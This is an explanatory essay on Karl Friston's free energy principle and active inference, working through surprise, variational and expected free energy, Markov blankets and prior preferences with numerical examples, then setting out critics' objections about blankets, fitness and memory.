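# The free energy principle and active inference as accounts of goal-directed agency

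## Surprise, free energy and Markov blankets

The free energy principle is a mathematical claim about anything that lasts while staying distinct from its surroundings, such as a cell or an animal. According to the principle, such a thing behaves as if it held beliefs about the outside world and kept a quantity called variational free energy low by revising those beliefs and by acting. Active inference is a family of models that apply this idea by treating perception, action and planning as problems of estimating probabilities. In the resulting account of agency, an agent's goals are the outcomes to which it assigns a high probability in advance.

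The free energy principle and active inference both come from Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist at University College London who was already known for his work in brain imaging, where his method for analysing scans became an international standard. Friston first proposed the principle as a theory of how the cerebral cortex responds to stimuli and then, between 2006 and 2010, as a theory of the whole brain. The earlier argument was that an organism that failed to minimise free energy could not go on existing. *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) extended the principle from brains to living things and argued instead that any system that exists and has a suitable boundary will appear to minimise free energy. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) extended it again, to every "thing" that can be statistically distinguished from other things, from quantum particles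 upwards. Maxwell Ramstead, who has written several papers with Friston, remarked in the abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026) that adherents rank the principle with Darwin's theory of evolution, while detractors see an overhyped and messy body of work.

### Surprise

An animal has to work out what is going on around it using only the signals that reach its senses. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone knocking on a watermelon to judge how ripe it is. The sound is the observation, and the ripeness is the hidden state.

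Solving a problem like this takes a generative model, a probability model of how hidden states produce observations. It has two parts. The prior, p(s), is the probability of each hidden state s before any observation. The likelihood, p(o|s), is the probability of an observation o if the hidden state is s. Suppose the prior probability that an animal has food nearby is 0.5. The animal notices a smell with probability 0.8 if food is there and 0.2 if it isn't. The overall probability of a smell is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

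The surprise of an observation, often called surprisal, is −ln p(o), the negative natural logarithm of its probability under the model. An observation that was certain has a surprise of zero, and surprise grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The smell has a probability of 0.5, so its surprise is −ln 0.5, or about 0.693 nats. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

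Surprise in this sense always depends on a model and is not a feeling. Being out of water is very surprising for a fish but ordinary for a cat. Surprise matters to biology because its long-run average equals entropy, a measure of how widely a system's states are spread (assuming, as Friston did in 2013, that such averages converge). An organism that keeps its average surprise low therefore stays within a narrow range of conditions, which is a large part of staying alive.

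Surprise, however, is usually impossible to calculate. The food example has only two hidden states to sum over, but a realistic model has vastly more. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) gives the example of a model with 80 unknown quantities, each with ten possible values. The sum then has 10^80 terms, about the number of electrons in the universe.

The same sum blocks exact inference. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, gives the posterior, that is, the correct belief after the observation:

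p(s|o) = p(o|s) p(s) / p(o)

The divisor, p(o), is the probability that nobody can compute. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) points out that a brain able to compute it could also infer the state of the world directly, without approximation.

### Variational free energy

Variational free energy is a way round this obstacle, which Friston took over from statistics and machine learning. Let q(s) be the belief that the animal currently holds about the hidden state, whether or not it is a good one. Then

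F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the animal's belief and the correct posterior, and the second is the surprise. The divergence is calculated by dividing each hidden state's probability under the belief by its probability under the posterior, taking the logarithm of each ratio, and averaging the logarithms, weighting each state by its probability under the belief. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the result, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is zero when the distributions match and positive when they differ, so F is never smaller than surprise and equals it exactly when the belief is the correct posterior.

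Written like this, the formula looks useless, because both terms contain quantities that were too expensive to compute. But the expensive parts cancel, and the same F is also

F = KL[q(s) || p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

where E_q means the average under the belief q. This version contains only the prior, the likelihood and the belief itself. Its first term, the complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The second, the accuracy, measures how well the belief accounts for the observation. In practice one considers only beliefs of some manageable shape, such as bell curves, and settles for the best of them, so that a gap between F and surprise usually remains. Machine learning researchers use the same quantity with its sign reversed, under the name "evidence lower bound". The "energy" is an analogy with thermodynamics, and F is not a quantity of fuel or heat.

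Once the animal smells something, the correct probability of food is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8 by Bayes' rule. If the animal still believes 50/50, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223, and F is 0.693 + 0.223 = 0.916. When the belief moves to 80/20, the divergence is zero and F falls to 0.693. If the belief overshoots to 99/1, F rises to 0.874. No belief can bring F below 0.693, because the surprise, −ln p(o), does not depend on q, so changing beliefs can at most close the gap between free energy and surprise.

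The animal can lower the surprise itself only by acting to get a different observation. In the example so far, a smell and no smell are equally probable, so acting would not change the surprise. If we raise the prior probability of food to 0.9, a smell has probability 0.74 and surprise 0.301, while no smell has probability 0.26 and surprise 1.347. An animal that smells nothing and correctly lowers its confidence in food to 69% has F = 1.347, and revising its belief further can't reduce that. If it then moves around until it detects a smell, F drops to 0.814 before it revises its belief. Once its confidence in food rises to 97%, F falls to 0.301.

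Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, identify perception with revising beliefs and action with changing observations, and they write that action can change only the surprise. This is slightly too simple, because a new observation also shifts the correct posterior and so can reopen the gap between it and the belief, as it did between 0.814 and 0.301 in the example. Still, of the two, only action can change the surprise.

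The altered example also suggests how a probability might function as a goal. An animal whose model makes food probable lowers its free energy by going where it can smell food. Planning ahead requires additional components, mainly a score for possible courses of action called expected free energy, in which wanted outcomes are represented as probable ones.

### Markov blankets

To define the boundary between an animal and its world in general terms, Friston borrowed the Markov blanket, a concept the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for Bayesian networks. These are diagrams in which each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second depends directly on the first. A node's Markov blanket consists of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it), its children (the nodes its own arrows lead to) and the children's other parents. Anyone who knows the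 values of all these can learn nothing more about the node from the rest of the network.

Bruineberg and colleagues adapt an example from Pearl. A house alarm goes off when it detects movement, and sometimes when there is a power surge. A burglar or the neighbour's cat can cause the movement. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have promised to phone the owner if they hear the alarm, though John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. The Markov blanket of "movement" contains its parents (the burglar and the cat), its child (the alarm), and the alarm's other parent (the power surge).

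The surge belongs in the Markov blanket even though it has nothing to do with movement. If the alarm has gone off, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely, so an owner estimating the probability of movement needs to know about the surge. The phone calls are not in the blanket, because an owner who already knows whether the alarm went off learns nothing more about movement from Gloria's call.

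In Pearl's setting, a statistician uses the blanket to identify which variables are safe to ignore. In the 2013 paper, Friston used it to distinguish a living system from its environment. The states inside the blanket are internal states, and those outside are external states. The blanket itself consists of sensory states and active states. Influence runs in a loop from external states to sensory, internal and active states in turn, then back to external states. Internal states do not directly influence sensory states, and external states do not directly influence active states. The inside and the outside therefore affect each other only through the blanket.

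A cell is the standard example. The chemistry inside it corresponds to the internal states, the medium around it to the external states, and its surface membrane to the sensory states. Friston assigns the active states to structures such as actin filaments, protein fibres beneath the membrane that help the cell change shape and move. For an animal with a nervous system, Kirchhoff and colleagues assign the sensory states to the sense organs and the active states to the muscles.

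Not everything has a Markov blanket. Friston argued in 2013 that a candle flame does not, because gas molecules stream away from its surface so fast that no pattern of interactions lasts long enough to form one.

In his 2019 monograph, Friston made having a Markov blanket part of the definition of a thing. He also described blankets nested within one another, such as those of organelles within cells, cells within brains, and commuters within a city. Researchers disagree about whether such a blanket is a real boundary in the world or only a feature of a model of it.

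The blanket supplies physical counterparts for the terms in the formula for F. External states correspond to the hidden state s, blanket states correspond to the observation o, and internal states encode the belief q. A system's equations of motion describe how its internal states change, but De Vries cautions that reading those states as a belief about the outside is an interpretation "not forced by the dynamics themselves".

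### The principle and the theories that use it

The free energy principle is a conditional statement, which *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) puts roughly as follows. If a system that changes partly at random has a Markov blanket, and one can describe it as continually updating a generative model of what causes its sensory states, then one can rewrite its equations of motion as a descent on variational free energy, apart from a circulating component. De Vries lists two further assumptions. The system's states must follow a fixed rule of change plus random noise, and they must have reached a steady state, in which the long-run probability of each state stays the same even though energy keeps flowing through the system, as it does through a living body.

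A conditional of this kind is mathematical, so observation cannot refute it. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) compares the free energy principle to Hamilton's principle of least action in mechanics, which also gives a general way to describe motion without specifying what any particular object will do. The review also calls the free energy principle "(almost) tautological".

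Observation can help show whether a given system meets the conditions. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) sets up such a check for a simulated chemical pattern whose spots grow and divide. The study also calculates a variational free energy for the spots, but states that nothing in their dynamics has to compute it.

Unlike the free energy principle, models of active inference are process theories, testable proposals about how a particular system minimises free energy, and they can be false of the system they describe. Friston made this distinction in *Of woodlice and men*, a 2018 interview with Martin Fortier and Daniel Friedman. One of his examples was predictive coding, the hypothesis that higher levels of the brain send predictions down to lower levels, which send back only the errors. If brains turned out not to work that way, the principle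 would be unaffected.

The same goes for the animal and its food. A biologist who proposed that a species has the model with the values 0.8 and 0.2, and revises its beliefs accordingly, would be making a claim about that species, and would have to abandon the claim if the animals ignored the smell.

Real tests need more elaborate models. Bruineberg and colleagues describe work from 2019 in which Thomas Parr, Friston and others compared several generative models that people might use to decide where to look. They recorded magnetic fields from the brain and tracked eye movements, then chose the model that best predicted both, with a penalty for complexity. It is less clear how much such tests can establish about active inference in general. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) describes active inference as falsifiable and cites recent attempts to distinguish it from rival theories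 of cognition. The paper also reports that some researchers complain that the theory's predictions differ too little from those of its rivals to put it at risk of refutation.

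## The case that agents minimise free energy and that their goals are prior preferences

The free energy principle is the claim that certain systems fit a certain description, which is weaker than the claim that they are agents with goals. Friston and other supporters argue for the stronger claim, starting from the fact that some things persist over time.

### From persistence to agency

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, ask what else must be true of a thing if it has characteristic states or characteristic ways of behaving. Their answer, which develops the one in Friston's 2019 monograph, comes to five steps:

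1. A thing that lasts keeps returning to a limited range of states. A person's temperature wanders, but it stays near 37 °C and comes back down after a fever.
2. Those states are therefore probable for that thing. If we record the share of time it spends in each state, the characteristic ones take up nearly all of it, and every other state has a high surprise.
3. The thing therefore moves as if it were avoiding surprise. If it did not tend to drift back from improbable states, it would spread out over more and more of them and lose its character.
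4. Its internal states then look like beliefs. The outside affects the inside only through the Markov blanket. Each condition of the blanket therefore goes with a most likely internal state, and also with a probability distribution over what is happening outside. An observer can pair the two and treat the internal state as standing for the distribution.
5. Its active states look like choices. They follow the same drift towards probable states, and they affect what the senses register, so the thing seems to act in order to get the sensations it expects.

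The third step has a precise form for systems in a steady state. De Vries gives it as

f(z) = (Γ + Q) ∇ log p(z)

Here z is the state of the system and its surroundings together, f(z) is the direction in which that state tends to move, and p(z) is its long-run probability. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which log p(z) rises fastest. Γ reflects the strength of the random noise, which keeps pushing the system towards less probable states. The Γ term counters this by moving the system towards more probable states, which are also less surprising, since surprise is −log p. The Q term only moves the system among states of equal probability.

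The argument's main attraction is that it assumes no purposes or rewards. Kirchhoff and colleagues show how something like a goal could arise without them. For a creature that cannot swim and has no expectations about water, a river is worth entering just to find out what happens. The creatures that enter it drown. After some generations of natural selection, the survivors have a built-in expectation that creatures like them are not found in water. Falling in would now be very surprising, so they keep away from the river.

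Some experimental evidence also supports this view. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) discusses a 2022 experiment in which neurons growing in a dish learned to control the paddle in the video game Pong. Nobody knows what a dish of neurons finds rewarding, but according to the free energy principle, the neurons should avoid unpredictable input. So whenever the paddle missed the ball, the experimenters delivered unpredictable noise or restarted the game unpredictably.

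This is good evidence, because the theory guided the design of the experiment before anyone had a result to explain. But Friston and his co-authors also say that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward, cannot explain such behaviour. That seems too strong, because if the neurons learn to avoid the noise, a reinforcement learning theorist can call the noise a punishment.

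### Pendulums and strange particles

None of the five steps requires the system to be alive, so the argument also applies to nonliving systems with a Markov blanket. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept this, and write that we can think of any system with a Markov blanket as "some rudimentary (or possibly sophisticated) 'agent'" gathering evidence for its own existence.

Kirchhoff and colleagues also ask whether this account is too broad to explain anything about autonomy, since it applies even to pendulums. Two pendulums hanging from the same movable beam fall into step because each moves the other through the beam. The beam is a Markov blanket because, once its motion is known, the state of one pendulum gives no further information about the other. When the pendulums are in step, the state of each is a good guide to the state of the other, so each counts as a model of the other. Kirchhoff and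 colleagues also treat the pendulums' positions as active states and their velocities as sensory states.

They answer by distinguishing mere active inference from adaptive active inference. The pendulums perform only mere active inference, since each responds to the beam's current motion. Adaptive active inference requires a generative model that covers future states, so that the system can compare what would follow from several actions and take the one with the lowest expected free energy. If pendulums could do this and could also jump between beams, they would seek out beams whose tiny tremors revealed other pendulums.

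The distinction does exclude the pendulums. However, the ability to look ahead is not part of any of the five steps, and a thing can persist and have a Markov blanket without it. On this answer, autonomy depends on what sort of model a system has, which persistence alone does not determine.

In the 2022 paper, Friston and colleagues try to draw the line in the terms of physics. They use "particle" for anything with internal states and a blanket, and divide particles in three ways:

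- **Inert or active.** An inert particle has no active states, so whatever happens inside it never shows on the outside. Their example is the interior of a black hole. An active particle has active states.
- **Dissipative or conservative.** Random fluctuations buffet a dissipative particle. In a conservative particle they have averaged away, as they arguably do in all large objects, and it follows its most likely path.
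- **Ordinary or strange.** In an ordinary particle, active states directly influence internal states. A strange particle is a conservative one in which they do not, so that news of its own actions reaches the inside only by way of the senses.

Only strange particles appear to have agency. Their own actions are among the hidden causes of what they sense, so the beliefs an observer attributes to their internal states must include beliefs about those actions, and the particles therefore appear to infer what they are doing.

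This is still a limited form of agency. Friston and colleagues give the example of a fish that, to an onlooker, is searching for food. On their account, the fish believes that it is being carried through the water in a way that happens to bring food to its mouth. It would need an even deeper model to recognise itself as the author of its movements.

The phrase "as if" runs through the whole paper, and Friston and colleagues explain why. An observer outside a particle can measure only its blanket, so the observer can say only that the inside looks as if it is drawing inferences. They connect this with the complete class theorem, a result in statistics. As they state it, for any behaviour and any preferences there are some prior beliefs that make the behaviour optimal. If someone who likes to stay dry walks into a storm without an umbrella, we can always suppose that they expected sunshine.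 An observer will therefore always find beliefs that fit, and finding them is weak evidence that the system has them. (Neuroscientists are not confined to the outside, as the paper acknowledges, since they can scan or dissect a brain.)

A year later, Friston and colleagues sorted behaviour into three grades. Reactive behaviour, like a thermostat's, only corrects departures from a set point. "Sentient" behaviour, which they think insects might show, involves planning based on the sensory consequences of actions, and they use the word without implying anything about feelings. Intentional behaviour, which mammals might show, works backwards from an intended end state. To model intentional behaviour, they add a separate penalty for actions that would put the end state out of reach. Their simulated Pong player failed at a harder version of the game but recovered when they added this penalty.

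### Expected free energy

The standard models represent an agent's goals as prior preferences. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, specify an agent by two models. A prediction model gives the probable results of each course of action, and a preference model gives the results that the agent favours, also as probabilities. The two combine in the expected free energy of an action a:

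G(a) = KL[q(s|a) || p\*(s)] + E_q[H(o|s)]

The first term, the risk, is the divergence between the hidden states the agent predicts if it takes the action, q(s|a), and the states it prefers, p\*(s). The second term, the ambiguity, depends on H(o|s), the entropy of the observations that a given hidden state would produce. It is high when observations reveal little about the hidden state. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(−G), so actions with lower scores are more probable.

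Suppose an agent prefers warm to cold by 0.9 to 0.1 and has two places to go. Place A is warm with probability 0.8 and place B with probability 0.5. If the senses work perfectly in both, only risk matters:

Risk of A = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044

Risk of B = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511

The agent chooses A 61% of the time. Strictly, the hidden state includes where the agent is as well as how warm it is. We assume the agent is indifferent between the places themselves, which adds the same constant to both scores and so doesn't affect the choice.

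Now suppose the agent's sense of temperature is useless in A, reporting warm or cold at random, and still perfect in B. Two equally likely reports have an entropy of ln 2, so A gains 0.693 of ambiguity and B gains none. The agent now chooses A only 44% of the time. It chooses the colder place more often because it can tell whether it is cold there. Da Costa and colleagues compare this to the drunkard who looks for lost keys under the streetlight, where the search will at least give a clear answer.

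The derivation from physics does not fully support this second half of the example. Friston and colleagues (2022) derive expected free energy for conservative particles, whose senses are free of noise. They call the ambiguity term redundant for describing these particles, because ambiguity is already at its minimum. Modellers keep the term so that their agents will seek informative situations. De Vries gets the same behaviour by giving the agent extra prior beliefs that favour informative observations.

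### Preferences and reward

In these models, log-probability plays the role that utility plays in economics and reward plays in reinforcement learning. The agent above values warmth more than cold by ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or about 2.2. A modeller can also convert rewards into preferences by making the probability of each state proportional to the exponential of its reward.

Da Costa and colleagues go further, holding that any reinforcement learner that meets their assumptions behaves exactly like some active inference agent. They assume that agent and environment evolve together as a random process, that a detailed enough description of the environment fixes everything the agent senses and does, and that the possible histories are countable. The result shows how general the language of active inference is, but it gives no reason to think that a particular learner contains a preference distribution,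 because the equivalence requires only "implicit" models that reproduce the learner's behaviour.

Minimising risk can also lead to different choices from maximising reward. A place that was warm 90% of the time would match the agent's preferences perfectly, so its risk would be zero. A place that was always warm would have a risk of ln(1/0.9), or 0.105. If the agent's senses worked perfectly in both places, it would slightly favour the one that is sometimes cold, which an agent that simply maximised warmth would never do.

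Da Costa and colleagues claim that agents minimising expected free energy have two practical advantages over agents maximising reward: they value information and avoid gambles. They illustrate this with a T-shaped maze in which one top arm pays $1,000 per step, the other costs $1,000, and the bottom arm holds a cue that shows which is which. The agent starts in the middle and has two moves. In their account, an active inference agent checks the cue and then collects $1,000 for certain, while a reward maximiser expects zero from every first move and picks one at random.

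I doubt that the maze shows either advantage.

The reward maximiser in the comparison looks only one move ahead. One that planned both moves would also leave the middle, because finding out where the money is makes the second move worth $1,000. Da Costa and colleagues enter the payoffs as log-probabilities, which the risk term averages, so an even chance of +1,000 and −1,000 counts the same as a certain zero. Going straight to a top arm reveals the layout just as well as the cue does, so with these payoffs the cue and the gamble score equally.

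They concede that a reward maximiser would behave as they say the active inference agent does if the rewards were changed slightly, to −1 for staying in the middle and −1,001 for the loss. Their better argument is that nobody can say whether the right figure for the loss is −1,001 or −1,005, and that such adjustments can have unexpected effects in complicated environments.

### Two meanings of "preferred"

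In the argument from persistence, a system's preferred states are the ones that this kind of system usually occupies. Da Costa and colleagues use this meaning in their derivation, where they interpret the system's own probability distribution over future paths as the agent's preferences. In their maze simulation, however, they chose the preferences themselves and made the arm with the money the preferred state. De Vries distinguishes the two meanings, using one symbol for the long-run distribution of the system's states and another for the preferences, which are a further assumption.

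In the warm and cold example, an agent that goes to A 61% of the time is warm about 68% of the time. Its preference of 0.9 for warmth cannot be a record of what usually happens to it, since it would be warm only 80% of the time even if it always went to A.

If "preferred" means "usual", the preferred distribution must include how often the agent is in each place. Being in A and warm then has a usual probability of 0.61 × 0.8, and being in A and cold has 0.61 × 0.2. If the agent goes to A, it predicts these outcomes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, each 1/0.61 times its usual probability. The risk of A is therefore ln(1/0.61), and exp(−G) is 0.61, which is the frequency we put in. The same would happen for an agent that went to A 10% of the time, or never left it, so the formula cannot explain why an agent goes where it does.

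It also follows that no system usually fails at its goals. A fluctuation can make it fail now and then, but whatever it does most of the time is what it prefers. On this account, someone who has tried for ten years to give up smoking, but has smoked on most days, prefers smoking, and a climber could hardly have the goal of reaching a summit that nobody has reached.

A defender can reply that the relevant habits belong to the species rather than the individual. Kirchhoff and colleagues treat natural selection as a slower form of the same process, and by that standard the creature that falls into the river has failed as a member of its species. This reply works well for temperature, food and drowning, but it does little to explain the climber's goal, because the climber's ancestors did not usually stand on that summit either.

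If "preferred" instead means what a modeller has specified, it is easy to explain how an agent can fail to reach its preferred states, but its goal can no longer be derived from the fact that it persists. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) say in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that goal-directedness does not follow from minimising free energy alone, and that specifying a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. De Vries sees more of a difference between preferences and rewards, because preferences are part of a generative model whose parameters the agent learns from experience. But Torresan and colleagues point out that, with some exceptions they cite, active inference agents cannot in general learn what they should do. And if an agent learned its preferences only from what usually happened to it, "preferred" would mean "usual" again.

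Their experiment shows how much the choice of preferences matters. Simulated agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one. There were ten agents of each kind, each making 200 attempts, and the kinds differed only in their preferences. Some agents had nearly all their preference on a single square, while others had it spread over several. Some had a different target for each step, while others had only the final goal. All ten agents with a single preferred square for each step succeeded on every attempt from the eighth onwards. Agents with only the final goal took longer to learn and kept making mistakes.

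Some of those mistakes came from the risk term itself. Agents with only the final goal came to rate certain routes that never reached it above routes that did. They had rarely tried the failing routes and had little idea where they led. A vague prediction diverges less from a sharp preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square does, and even on a correct route the agent is on the wrong square until it arrives. Similarly, a place the agent knows nothing about, and so rates as equally likely to be warm or cold, has a risk of 0.511, while a place it knows to be cold nine times out of ten has a risk of 1.758. A low risk can therefore reflect either ignorance about where an action leads or a good chance of reaching the goal.

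A biologist could still propose a process theory on which some animal's brain contains a distribution like the one a modeller specifies. But the biologist could not infer from the fact that the animal has survived whether its preference for warmth was 0.9 or 0.6.

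## Objections that the account does not pick out agents

Critics of the free energy principle doubt that an animal's survival reveals its preferences, or even that the animal is an agent. They start with the Markov blanket because it has to mark where an agent ends and its surroundings begin.

### Is the blanket in the world or in the model?

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two ideas that are both called Markov blankets. A Pearl blanket is the set of variables in a statistical model that someone needs to estimate another variable. A Friston blanket is a supposed physical boundary, such as the edge of a cell. They compare Pearl blankets to the contour lines on a map, which don't exist in the landscape itself, and Friston blankets to rivers, which do.

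Critics object that supporters of the principle conflate Pearl blankets, which separate variables in a statistical model, with the physical boundaries of systems. In 2018, for example, Micah Allen and Friston wrote that "the very existence of a system depends upon conserving its boundary", and called that boundary a "Markov blanket". Statisticians' good reasons for trusting Pearl blankets don't extend to physical boundaries such as cell membranes.

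Bruineberg and colleagues trace the slide to a simulation in Friston's 2013 paper, the "primordial soup". Particles move through a thick fluid and affect their neighbours through mechanical and electrochemical forces. Friston prevented a third of them from exerting any electrochemical force on the others. The particles settled into a blob, and Friston looked for a blanket inside it as follows:

1. Record which particles affect which others electrochemically at the end of the run.
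2. Find the eight most densely connected particles and designate them as internal.
3. Put their parents, their children and their children's other parents in the blanket.
4. Label the blanket particles that external particles influence as sensory, and the rest of the blanket as active.

The blanket particles surround the internal ones, much as a membrane surrounds a cell. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the forces act only at short range and the particles are tightly packed. They also point out that the number eight was mostly arbitrary. The record of which particles affect which, they add, leaves out the mechanical forces and would have been different with another threshold for counting two particles as connected. The simulation therefore shows that a modeller who picks a cluster can find a blanket around it, but not that the soup has divided itself into an agent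 and an environment.

The second example is the knee-jerk reflex. Either a command from the patient's brain or a tap from the doctor's hammer can trigger the nerve cells in the spine that make the leg kick. If we take the brain's command as the internal state, the spinal cells are its child and the hammer is that child's other parent, so the hammer is part of the patient's blanket. The power surge entered the blanket of "movement" in the alarm example in the same way, which did no harm because the owner of the house only wanted to estimate a probability. But a blanket that includes the hammer is plainly wrong as an account of where the patient ends.

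Adding detail to the diagram would change the blanket without changing anything about the patient. The hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. If we include those steps, the signal replaces the hammer in the blanket. There is also no obvious place to stop adding steps. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a remark by Anderson that there is always some cause even closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. The right amount of detail depends on the available data and on what the modeller wants to know. Anyone who wants to use a blanket to find an agent's boundary must therefore first justify one model over the others, and that choice already largely determines where the boundary falls.

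Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that the division is too sharp. A scientist can start with a blanket as a mere tool and gradually add what is known about the real boundary, such as the processes by which a cell builds its own membrane. The model becomes more realistic, and the blanket remains the part that deals with boundaries.

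In *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, Kiefer and Hohwy defend realism more directly. They point out that contour lines represent something real, the height of the ground. Even if a modeller's interests determine which of several blankets to study, all of them may still be real.

This seems right, but it doesn't help to find the agent. If the patient's leg contains many real blankets, we still need some other way to choose among them. Kiefer and Hohwy more or less accept this. They write that distinguishing organisms from their environments is something "we can do well enough without" the principle, and that the principle is interesting because it explains how systems maintain their boundaries once we have identified them. Wanja Wiese, who has also written with Friston, argues similarly in a commentary published with Bruineberg and colleagues' article. Wiese says that many theories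 of mind assume a boundary without deriving it, and that the principle adds a way to read internal states as beliefs.

Friston makes a stronger claim. According to Bruineberg and colleagues' response, his commentary held that scientists use Markov blankets to "carve nature at its joints", while granting that there are many ways to carve it. Software that searched data for blankets would remove arbitrary choices like the number eight. But someone would still have to decide what to measure and how finely, and the software could still find a blanket around something that is not an agent, because the definition of a blanket does not rule this out.

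### Persisting and minimising free energy

Suppose that everyone agreed on the boundaries. It would still be unclear whether the principle tells us anything special about living things. The argument for treating it as a first principle of biology goes roughly like this:

1. A living thing behaves adaptively if it acts on its surroundings so as to stay out of equilibrium with them and avoid abrupt changes such as melting.
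2. It does this exactly when it keeps its vital variables, such as temperature, within certain bounds.
3. It keeps them within bounds exactly when it keeps its average surprise below some limit.
4. Free energy is never smaller than surprise, so a thing that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low.
5. Anything that keeps its free energy low will therefore hold together.

Friston and Klaas Stephan illustrated the idea in 2007 with an imaginary winged snowflake. An ordinary snowflake drifts into warm air and melts, but the winged one can fly to an altitude where it stays frozen, and so avoids states that would be surprising for a snowflake.

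Step 4 is mathematics, but steps 2 and 3 translate between physics, biology and information theory largely by definition. In 2012, Friston and two co-authors similarly called fitness and negative free energy "the same thing". In another commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, Walter Veit and Heather Browning see no reason to believe this. Fitness concerns survival and reproduction, and nobody has explained how minimising free energy contributes to them.

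An organism can do well by the standard of fitness without preserving itself or staying in the states usual for its kind. A Pacific salmon that swims upriver, breeds and dies has reproduced successfully but has not preserved itself. The first amphibian to leave the water was in a very unusual state for its kind, but its descendants did well. A defender can appeal again to the species rather than the individual, but then needs a further argument to get back to the individual animal, which is what we would ordinarily call an agent.

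It is also unclear which way the argument runs. Step 5 is the claim that whatever keeps its free energy low persists. In 2013, Friston wrote that "systems that do not minimize free energy cannot exist", which amounts to the claim that whatever persists minimises free energy. Neither claim follows from the other. An animal lost in a desert might do everything possible to lower its free energy and still die of thirst, because minimising a quantity does not guarantee that it becomes low. That would be a counterexample to step 5 if the step were taken to cover every system that tries to minimise free energy, but it would not count against the 2013 claim. A pebble that lasted a million years without minimising free energy would refute the 2013 claim but not step 5.

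A defender might say that the pebble does minimise free energy, in some trivial way. But then pebbles and people both minimise it. Even if the things that persist are exactly the things that keep their free energy low, a criterion of agency has to pick out only some of them.

Organicists, who think that biologists should explain living things as whole organisms with a history, object to a more basic part of the argument, its assumption that an organism keeps returning to a fixed set of states. For a gas in a container, a physicist can list the relevant variables in advance, such as temperature and pressure. Giuseppe Longo, Maël Montévil and other organicists argue that nobody can do this for organisms, because evolution and development keep changing which variables matter. For example, a list of variables for the first fish would not have included the condition of feathers, which evolved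 much later.

Defenders can reply that although a caterpillar never returns to being a caterpillar, each new generation of the species goes through the same stages, so the whole life cycle can count as characteristic. In 2021, Lance Da Costa, Friston and colleagues also showed how to drop the strong assumption of ergodicity, which roughly means that a system's average over a long time matches the average over all its possible states. This answers one of the organicists' complaints. But the 2021 work still assumed that the probabilities of those states do not change over time. Such probabilities require a fixed set of possible states, which the organicists say organisms lack. The assumption of unchanging probabilities is also, strictly speaking, false of every individual animal, since every animal eventually dies.

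It may still be a useful idealisation over a few hours or days. These objections concern whether the principle can serve as a foundation for biology, and a biologist could accept all of them and still use the models alongside others. Bruineberg and colleagues themselves recommend using a variety of methods.

### Memory and the blanket

The principle also requires that, once we know the present state of the blanket, the inside tells us nothing more about the outside. If i is the internal state, e the external state and b the state of the blanket, then

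p(i, e | b) = p(i | b) p(e | b)

Even if the inside and outside of a system influence each other only through its blanket, they need not be independent given the blanket's present state. Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl explain why in their commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues. Pearl's theorems apply to diagrams without loops. When influence runs in a loop, the inside and outside can both depend on past events that cannot be recovered from the blanket's present state.

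They give the example of a friend who hands you a phone number on a piece of paper. You memorise the number and put the paper away in a box. Say the number has six digits and every number is equally likely. To someone who knows only that your senses now register a closed box, the probability that you remember 402917 is one in a million, and so is the probability that the paper has 402917 on it. If the condition held, the probability of both would be one in a million million. It is actually one in a million, because you remember the number on the paper.

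This matters for an account of agency because a squirrel that remembers where it buried a nut violates the condition, as does nearly anything that plans from what it has learned.

Parr, Friston and colleagues had argued in 2021 that such memories can exist while a system is still approaching its steady state, even if the condition holds once it arrives. Bruineberg and colleagues answer that the principle would then be most interesting away from the steady state, where there are no Friston blankets. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl propose a better repair, in which the inside and the outside should be independent given the whole history of what the system has sensed and done, since what you know about the world depends on everything you have ever sensed. This fits the phone number, because your history includes reading it. However, it would require a new version of the principle, which they hope someone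 can construct. Friston's 2022 paper on path integrals takes a related approach, describing things by the paths they take as well as the states they occupy.

Other critics have challenged the mathematics. Bruineberg and colleagues report that Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found inconsistencies in how Friston and others had defined Markov blankets over the years. Friston and colleagues partly accepted this and answered one counterexample by restricting the principle to systems with "sparse flows", in which certain parts do not directly influence certain others. For a time they relied on a conjecture linking this pattern of influence to the independence that a blanket requires. It appeared in the first version of a 2022 paper but not in the second. Miguel Aguilera and Christopher Buckley think the restriction is so specific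 that few natural boundaries are likely to satisfy it.

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021) raises a different problem. In Bruineberg and colleagues' summary, the free energy gradients in the theory describe the average over many possible histories of a system, and may therefore give no information about what a particular agent does. For example, if half the animals that reach a fork go left and half go right, their average path runs straight between the two branches, where no animal goes.

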